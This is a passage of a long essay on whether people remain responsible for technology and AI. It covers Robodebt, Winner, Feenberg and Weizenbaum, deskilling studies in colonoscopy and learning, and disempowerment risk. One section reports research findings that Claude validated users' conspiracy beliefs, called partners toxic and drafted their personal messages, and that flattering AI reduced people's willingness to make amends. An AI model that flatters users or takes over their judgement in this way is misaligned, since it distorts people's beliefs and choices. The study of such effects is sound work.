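Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income the person had reported each fortnight. A man who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then lost his job would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so his unemployment benefit would look like an overpayment. The government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

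The software in this case did its arithmetic correctly, though the episode may look like a machine turning against the people it should have served. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead with the scheme, which promised large savings, and kept it running for years despite complaints.

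Many writers think that when technology seems to turn on us, the real danger usually comes from the people and institutions behind it. People buy the computer, connect it to the tax records and decide which complaints to ignore. They often profit from these decisions and could make different ones. If everyone blames the machine, those people escape blame, and reformers may fix the software while leaving the same people free to misuse the next version. On this view, the town with the invented dam should worry less about its gate than about a council that let the last keepers retire to save on wages.

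### Winner: sleepwalking instead of machine will

Anyone who holds that people are in charge of technology has to explain why so many people feel that they aren't. The political theorist Langdon Winner tried to do this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) without supposing that machines have a will. He traces his interest in the subject to December 1964, when a speaker at Berkeley, referring to the university, told students that a machine can become so odious that they must put their bodies "upon the gears" and make it stop. Winner likewise counts organisations and methods as technology, along with devices.

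He says people used to be confident that they understood what they had made, that they controlled it, and that it was neutral, so any good or harm came from how they used it. These beliefs are more or less true of a hammer but much less true of an electricity grid. No single engineer understands all of the grid, nobody can switch it off without endangering lives, and it affects where people live and when they sleep, whatever they use the power for.

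Winner noticed that people in large technical systems often change their ends to suit the means they already have, rather than choosing means to suit their ends. He calls this "reverse adaptation". For example, a space agency that has finished its mission looks for another one that needs rockets, and a company advertises to create demand for whatever its factories can produce. In its introduction to an excerpt from Winner's book, Mars Hill Audio quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton on the same tendency, in which know-how "takes on an ultimate value".

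One of Winner's later essays gives an example of this. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester. Ordinary tomatoes were too soft for it, so plant breeders produced tougher ones, which tasted worse. Only large farms could afford the machine, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers, breeders and large growers all had reasonable aims, and nobody set out to ruin the small farmers.

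Reverse adaptation is harder to notice than misspecification. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory eventually discovered that he had asked for the wrong thing. If he had come to regard a full warehouse as the purpose of the business, he would not have discovered any mistake, because he would have changed his intentions to fit what the machine did.

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner writes that we "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He blames the belief that tools are neutral, which leads people to see no need to examine a design before adopting it, and the belief that technology develops by its own logic, which leads them to think there is nothing to decide. He also criticises assessments that list a device's good and bad effects but ignore how it reorganises life. An assessment of cars might include exhaust fumes and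 quicker journeys but omit that shops moved to the edge of town, where people without cars can't reach them.

Winner's reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* fits this diagnosis. Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night he brings it to life, and Winner thinks his real fault is never taking responsibility for finding it a place in the world. To cure sleepwalking, Winner proposes a kind of Luddism for the sake of knowledge, in which people disconnect a system for a while to learn how much depends on it. This is easy to do with a family's television but not with systems that can't be safely switched off, such as a hospital's electricity supply.

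Sleepwalking describes Robodebt poorly, since lawyers had told officials what was wrong, but it fits the tomato growers better. The difference affects the remedy, because courts and elections can remove officials who knowingly do harm but can do little about a result that nobody chose.

### Feenberg: the choices inside a design

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Herbert Marcuse, argues that politics already enters technology when people decide what counts as a good design. Several designs usually meet the technical requirements, and the choice among them depends on whose interests count.

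One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers on American steamboats killed about 5,000 people. Engineers knew that thicker walls and safety valves would help, but owners objected to the cost and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress imposed strict rules in 1852, and the accident rate fell sharply. An engineer today would regard a safety valve as part of a proper boiler rather than as a political demand.

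Feenberg calls settled standards of this kind a "technical code". His argument complicates the four standards for judging a machine, because the specifications of its parts may already reflect the outcome of an old dispute over people's interests. It also gives critics of technology a way to act, which Heidegger didn't, since people who once changed the specification of a boiler could change others. Users sometimes make such changes themselves. In the 1980s, the French telephone service gave its subscribers Minitel terminals for looking up information, but many of them used the terminals to message strangers.

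The boiler also shows the limits of Feenberg's claim. Congress could require a thicker wall, but it couldn't make a thin one safe by law. People also may not get the chance to contest a design, even if it is contestable in principle. Passengers could see that boilers exploded, but someone denied a loan because of a trained network's output may never learn which of the network's assumptions to object to. She could still object to the bank's choice of training data, or to its use of the network at all.

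### Weizenbaum and Leo XIV: decisions people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that some tasks should never go to a computer, whatever its design. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions. It dismayed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues, in outline:

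1. A computer may be able to make legal or psychiatric judgements, and some of them may be correct.
2. Judging a person well requires an understanding that comes from living a human life, with its fears, losses and attachments.
3. A computer hasn't lived such a life, so even its correct judgements rest on a basis that no one should accept.
4. People therefore ought not to give it such tasks.

*Judging Computation* quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that computers "can flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than the most patient human being. The SSRC's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains his distinction between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and can take non-mathematical factors into account.

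Weizenbaum's objection goes further than Danaher's objection to algorithms. Danaher worries about decisions people can't follow, so a machine that clearly explained its decisions might satisfy him, but it would not satisfy Weizenbaum.

The drawback of Weizenbaum's position is easiest to see in a court. Suppose, with invented figures, that human judges wrongly jail 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly jail 10. Keeping the human judges then means wrongly jailing 20 more people. Weizenbaum would have to reply that being judged by a machine wrongs all 1,000 defendants, because a machine could never share their situation, but the people wrongly jailed might not find this convincing.

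Weizenbaum's argument is much stronger where the value of an act depends on who performs it. If a surgeon's mistake kills a man and the hospital's software writes the letter of apology to his widow, she hasn't really received an apology. But a patient who has an X-ray mostly wants the right diagnosis. Weizenbaum's conclusion therefore seems right for some of the tasks he had in mind. The hard cases are those, such as sentencing, where it matters both that the decision is accurate and who makes it.

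Weizenbaum was less persuasive about which research to forbid. Stephen Downes, who finds this part of the argument weak, reports that Weizenbaum wanted people to reject projects that ought to disgust every civilised person, and projects that clearly have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Weizenbaum put automatic speech recognition in the second group. He reasonably feared that governments would use it to monitor telephone calls, but it also lets people who can't use their hands write letters. Nearly every important invention has side effects that nobody entirely foresees.

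Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion from religious premises. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on AI, he writes that AI systems have no body or experience, feel no joy or pain, and don't know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. He drew on the encyclical that October in a speech to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He told them that AI's future is not predetermined, so people are responsible for guiding its applications, changing them and, when necessary, refusing them.

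Pope Leo XIV said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. His position leaves more room for machines than Weizenbaum's, because a judge might consult one and still stay in control. The Pope's examples include lists of suspects and border databases, which risk reducing a person to a piece of data. He also urged governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

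He opposes giving AI systems legal personality because he fears that it would obscure which people are responsible and leave those who suffer harm to deal with a faceless entity. This worry applies whether or not machines have experiences. Companies are already legal persons, and their owners sometimes hide behind them. An AI system that could own property and take the blame might be even easier to hide behind. The Australians who received automated demands for money they didn't owe had some experience of dealing with a faceless entity, even though the law never treated the software as a person.

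### Sceptics about superintelligence

Several recent writers have combined the case for human responsibility with doubts about how capable machines can become. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible". He was arguing against the mathematician Irving John Good, who had claimed in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Floridi compared people who feared this to someone imagining monsters in a dark room when they could turn on the light. His evidence included Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that he said worked "no better than kitchen paper" because it soaked up whatever people told it. Microsoft had to withdraw it after 16 hours because it had picked up racist abuse from Twitter users.

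Floridi's more lasting point is that simple machines succeed when people build environments to suit them. A dishwasher could never wash up at a sink, but it works inside the box its makers put around it. This resembles Winner's reverse adaptation. If a city redesigned its streets for driverless cars, the cars might work very well, but pedestrians might find it hard to cross the road.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares AI models to mirrors because they reflect patterns in the records people have left behind. In her view, a model's reflection of human thought is no more a mind than a reflection of a face is a face. She worries that people will treat the reflection as an authority and lose confidence in their own ability to think and to become something new. Because the records come from the past, models also reflect past injustices. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental recruiting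 tool that had learned from old applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) focus more on how AI spreads than on what it is. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still have enormous effects. Their thesis describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future, and recommends how people should treat it. A reader could accept the recommendation and reject the prediction.

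The prediction relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell illustrates with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, which would give people time to keep control. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they also think existing institutions are sufficient for keeping control, whereas Leo XIV thinks the necessary institutions are what the world most urgently lacks.

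In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of the long run. That is fair, but they then need to specify what would change their own view. One thing they care about, the reliability of AI agents, can be measured. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they helped to write a proposal for testing it separately from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth is much easier to use safely than one that might fail unpredictably at any of the ten, even if both are right 90 per cent of the time.

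Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and read the 81 left after removing duplicates and less relevant papers. Most of these papers treated AI as an agent developing on its own and hardly mentioned who owned it, who paid for it, or where the chips and electricity would come from. Bareis and colleagues also criticise papers that give precise probabilities for unprecedented events, because the numbers make speculation look like measurement. They conclude that many of the futures described are "wishful worries" that draw attention away from present harms, and that companies benefit from the drama.

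Their finding about the 81 papers is useful, but it doesn't extend to every argument about existential risk. They admit that the databases leave out much of the debate. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment, which is almost entirely about companies, governments and culture, appeared after the search. A company may also profit either from talk of dangerous AI or from denying the danger, so we can't tell from motives alone whether the danger is real.

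Recent AI results in mathematics and programming have made some of these writers' claims outdated. The table separates those claims from ones that would hold no matter how capable machines became. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) is the source for Weizenbaum's view of language.

| Writer | Claim about limits | Position in late 2026 | Claim that does not need the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | no general solution to understanding everyday language is possible | overtaken, at least for what programs can do with language | people should keep some decisions that a machine would make well |
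| Floridi | true AI is utterly implausible | overtaken as a reason to dismiss the subject, though no machine yet surpasses people at everything | people reshape the world to suit machines |
| Vallor | models reflect what people have already recorded | overtaken if it means that they can't find anything new | the reflection includes old injustices, and people may trust it too much |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | most advances are inventions, with diffusion still distant | overtaken for chatbots and programming, less clearly elsewhere | reliability needs its own tests, and organisations choose what to adopt |
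| Bareis and colleagues | scarce resources and falling research productivity make runaway progress implausible | overtaken as a reason to expect an early halt | forecasts should consider owners, money and infrastructure |

Floridi told people to stop worrying about superintelligence partly because he thought it wouldn't happen. Without that premise, his reassurance is weaker than his claims about responsibility. People still have to answer for their technology, but it may be much harder to control.

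### Responsible people who cannot stop

Fishermen off Newfoundland caught cod for about five centuries. In the second half of the twentieth century, large trawlers with sonar could find the fish almost anywhere, and the stock collapsed. If one captain had left fish in the sea, somebody else would have caught them. Government scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because the boats kept finding them. When the scientists corrected their figures and advised deep cuts to the catch, ministers made smaller cuts to protect jobs. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and reopened it commercially only in 2024, on a small scale.

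People built the trawlers, profited from them and decided how much to catch, so nobody would say that the trawlers turned against the fishermen. But competition left each captain with little power to save the cod, people did not understand the danger, and the boats could deplete the cod faster than ministers were willing to act. People could have decided otherwise together, but no captain could have prevented the collapse alone. The case also counts against relying on existing institutions, because Canada had legal authority over most of the fishing grounds from 1977 and still acted too late.

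AI developers face similar competition. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company that year. A critic could say this shows that Musk chose freely, and a defender could reply that his rivals would have gone ahead without him. Both may be right, since someone can choose freely even when competition has made the options worse. The institute later co-sponsored the Vatican meeting at which Leo XIV called for shared standards and independent oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

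Institutions can also restrict which objections people feel able to make. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* recount Weizenbaum's story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative.

Winner saw that finding the people in charge might not settle the matter. In a passage that *Reframing Technocracy* quotes, he asks "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He means to ask whether some requirements of an advanced technological society prevail whoever holds power. Leggett, one of the few authors in the Bareis review to discuss economic power, calls the market a machine that people have built and given a single goal, a return on capital. The comparison is loose, because a parliament can tax or regulate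 a market, but it suggests that institutions may not be easier to control than computers.

People can also be responsible for something they cannot undo. In 1859, Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Victoria, Australia, for hunting. He was responsible for them, but within a few decades no one could get rid of their descendants.

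## Does delegation weaken human judgement? The evidence

Most proposals for keeping machines under human control rely on people who can still judge well, such as an officer who doubts an alarm or a council that notices its formula has gone wrong. If delegation weakens judgement, it weakens these safeguards too. Vallor and Bainbridge gave reasons to expect this, since people lose skills they don't practise, but we can't work out from those reasons how much skill people lose or how fast.

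A doctor who uses a program to find growths in the bowel may get worse at finding them herself. She may also stop checking the program's suggestions, even if her own skill hasn't declined. She may lose some moral skill, such as judging how much to tell a frightened patient. She may or may not recover what she loses once the program is gone. Researchers have measured technical skill and checking several times, but moral skill and recovery much less.

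### Finding growths without the program

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds adenomas, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of skill because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

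Before they had the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Many earlier trials reported that doctors find more with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, part of this apparent benefit comes from that decline.

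The study's main weakness is that AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish rushing from lost skill.

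Differences between the patients are a less convincing explanation for the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, per colonoscopy.

Some doctors object to calling the result a loss. In a published letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts a program to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at those things.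 In a reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for more rigorous trials.

### Does the loss last?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

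| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may have been temporary, because during the period when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

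The Norwegian result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, but an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last colonoscopies in the study, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

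*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI. All the studies above tested doctors who had trained without the program, so they can't show what happens to those who never learn to work without it, which was Bainbridge's worry about later generations of plant operators.

### Help that gives the answer

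Experiments on learning can avoid the problem of comparing two periods by randomly assigning people to use AI or not. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Of these, 191 had an AI assistant and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

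People who had used the assistant did worse on these problems than people who had worked alone, and they gave up more readily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped a problem chose not to try. This is good evidence that AI use can reduce performance and effort immediately afterwards. It is weaker evidence of lost skill, because the other group had just been practising, and people who suddenly lose a convenient tool may be annoyed. The test also came only minutes after the help, so it can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

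The effect of AI help on learning depends greatly on the form of the help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of help with mathematics among nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. Students with a version that gave hints written with teachers' input and did not reveal the answers did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI, and about as well as them in the exam.

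So the hints largely prevented the harm, but they didn't improve exam results, even though students who had them more than doubled their practice scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both versions were working well.

### Go players who got better

The best-known evidence that superior machines can improve human decisions comes from professional players of the board game Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after programs began beating the best players in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before.

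Part of the rise may be because programs naturally give high ratings to players who copy programs. But programs also win nearly every game against people, so their ratings of moves are still useful.

Go players are also unusual in that they study with a program after the game or between tournaments but have to choose their moves without it, and they soon find out whether they chose well. The Go evidence refutes the idea that people lose heart or stop thinking once a machine surpasses them, but because these players don't delegate their moves to the program, it doesn't show what would happen if they did.

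Hospitals could copy some of these conditions. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" practice, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without AI. This resembles what Bainbridge wanted for plant operators, but if the AI does find more growths, doctors practising without it will miss more of them in patients, unless they practise on a simulator.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes a course that exposes learners to small doses of AI failure, as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Students might be flattered by a chatbot or catch it inventing a reference, then practise deciding whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Similar training has helped people recognise misinformation. Komissarov says nobody has yet tested the approach for AI, and so far he supports it with informal observations from his own teaching.

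### Accepting wrong advice

A person can keep a skill and still fail to use it when a machine offers an answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

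Following advice can be the right choice. If a radiologist working alone is right 80 times in 100 and a program is right 95 times, she will do better by accepting everything it suggests than by ignoring it. But she will then miss all five of its errors, so the hospital shouldn't count her as a safeguard. A radiologist helps most if she can tell when the program is likely to be wrong, but the experiment suggests that even experts find this difficult.

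People may also stop checking for reasons that have little to do with ability. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, pointed out that a doctor who overrules an AI system and is wrong will have to defend the decision. A doctor may therefore feel safer agreeing with the system even when they suspect it is mistaken. A hospital could remove that pressure by not punishing doctors for reasonable disagreement, but training wouldn't remove it.

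Outside medicine, much of the evidence is self-reported. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't show which came first, and some of the confidence may have been justified.

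Failing to check may eventually lead to loss of skill. In an eye-tracking experiment that both the Polish and the Norwegian researchers cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who waits for a mark instead of searching gets less practice at searching. No study has followed the same doctors long enough to confirm this link.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

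In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people delegate of their own accord, rather than in experiments where researchers give them a task. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading individual users' messages.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to rank economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really think that. Or she might see the forest accurately and value it, but submit a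 comment written by the assistant that doesn't express her view.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as most requests for help with code. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For actions, "mild" includes asking whether to send a message now, and "severe" means handing over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

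| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are therefore rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

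In the worst cases involving beliefs, Claude agreed with users that they were victims of a conspiracy, or told them they were prophets. In those involving values, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In those involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this help and seldom argued with it. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and Claude as obliging.

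The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, they appeared to have done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Some said afterwards, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements, but people who have adopted a machine's values may not notice, or may not go back and tell the machine if they do.

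In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got approval more often than average. Approval was less common than average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained its models on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic trains to predict people's preferences neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

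Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, different users, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

The figures for severe cases are less certain than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that a low rate of false alarms could distort the count. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 6,000 as severe for actions, those mistakes alone would account for the whole figure in the table. The figures could also be too low, because the first screening discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and regret was not counted unless users typed it. Sharma and colleagues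 say they offer a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

The study also has no comparison group. People sent regrettable messages on the advice of friends long before chatbots existed, and some of Claude's users might have done worse without it. The study does not measure whether anyone's judgement declined, either. The researchers define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by what the person can still do, and they deny that losing a skill is always disempowering, giving the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The study is therefore good evidence that some people hand value-laden decisions to a machine, but only indirect evidence about how this affects them over time.

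### What is known about moral judgement

A few experiments come closer to testing moral skill. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with AI models. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better. Apologising requires people to consider that they may have been wrong, which is a skill Vallor would care about.

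In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting it a general goal, on a range from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16 per cent asked for full honesty. The vague goal apparently let people profit from false reports without having to lie themselves.

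Both experiments measured a machine's effect on people while they were using it or just afterwards, so neither shows that anyone lost a moral skill. Someone who cheats through a machine may still be honest in a shop later the same day.

The evidence from colonoscopy may not carry over directly to morality. There is a reason to expect moral skill to hold up better, because people who delegate moral decisions at work still have to deal with their children and neighbours, whereas a doctor who stops looking for growths at work has nowhere else to practise. But a decline in moral skill would be harder to notice. A laboratory test can show whether the tissue a doctor removed was an adenoma, but there is no similar test for whether an official was unkind.

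A better study could follow officials who decide appeals from people in financial hardship. Researchers would randomly assign offices to one of three arrangements for a year: officials decide alone, receive an AI recommendation with every case, or see the recommendation only after writing down their own decision. Before the year, just after it and six months later, all officials would decide the same kinds of invented cases without AI. Some cases would include a morally important fact that the rules don't mention, such as that the claimant missed a deadline while nursing a dying brother. Raters who didn't know which office a decision came from would record whether the official noticed the fact, gave it reasonable weight and took responsibility for the result.

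If officials normally noticed such facts in 60 per cent of files and AI reduced this to 50, the researchers would need nearly 400 files in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because decisions by the same official tend to be alike. The test after six months would show whether the loss lasted, and including trainees would show whether people who start with AI ever acquire the skill. People could still disagree about what counts as reasonable weight, but the study could show whether officials had stopped noticing the relevant facts.

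### What experts expect

Without such studies, people have to rely partly on expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks from an earlier catalogue, which lists over-reliance and loss of human agency as separate risks.

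Over-reliance ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when experts in each area rated how severe the harm would be. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something. The scale's clearest thresholds were deaths and financial losses, and a gradual decline in judgement might cause few of either within the survey's five-year period.

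The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts for that estimate and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 71 per cent. They also describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

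## Could people take back what they have delegated?

Counting votes is one of the more important jobs a democracy can give to a machine, and the Netherlands took it back in about three years. By 2006 most Dutch voters cast their ballots on machines. That October a campaign group showed on television how to swap the chips in the most common model so that it would miscount. The government withdrew its approval of the machines, and the Dutch have voted on paper since 2009.

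If people could always take back what they have delegated, gradual disempowerment might be long and unpleasant, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because an existential loss has to be permanent. Anyone who fears it as an existential catastrophe has to explain what would stop people from reversing it.

### When is a loss of control permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and no realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on machines and temporary delegation therefore don't qualify.

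One model represents human agency at time *t* by a number, H(*t*), which runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. Q is the probability that people will keep or regain their agency, given some hazardous process such as a steady transfer of decisions to AI. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q.

A country might hand its government to an AI system for a five-year emergency while its civil servants wait to return. In the third year, H might be 0.1 and Q 0.95. A neighbouring country that has delegated less might have an H of 0.4 but a Q of only 0.05, because nobody there remembers how to run a ministry. The neighbour is much closer to an existential loss, although a visitor would think the country under emergency rule was worse off.

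Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Spaniards lived under Franco's dictatorship for 36 years and then built a democracy. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why no way of reversing it will ever become available.

Their accounting also leaves room for a loss that happens without any disaster:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

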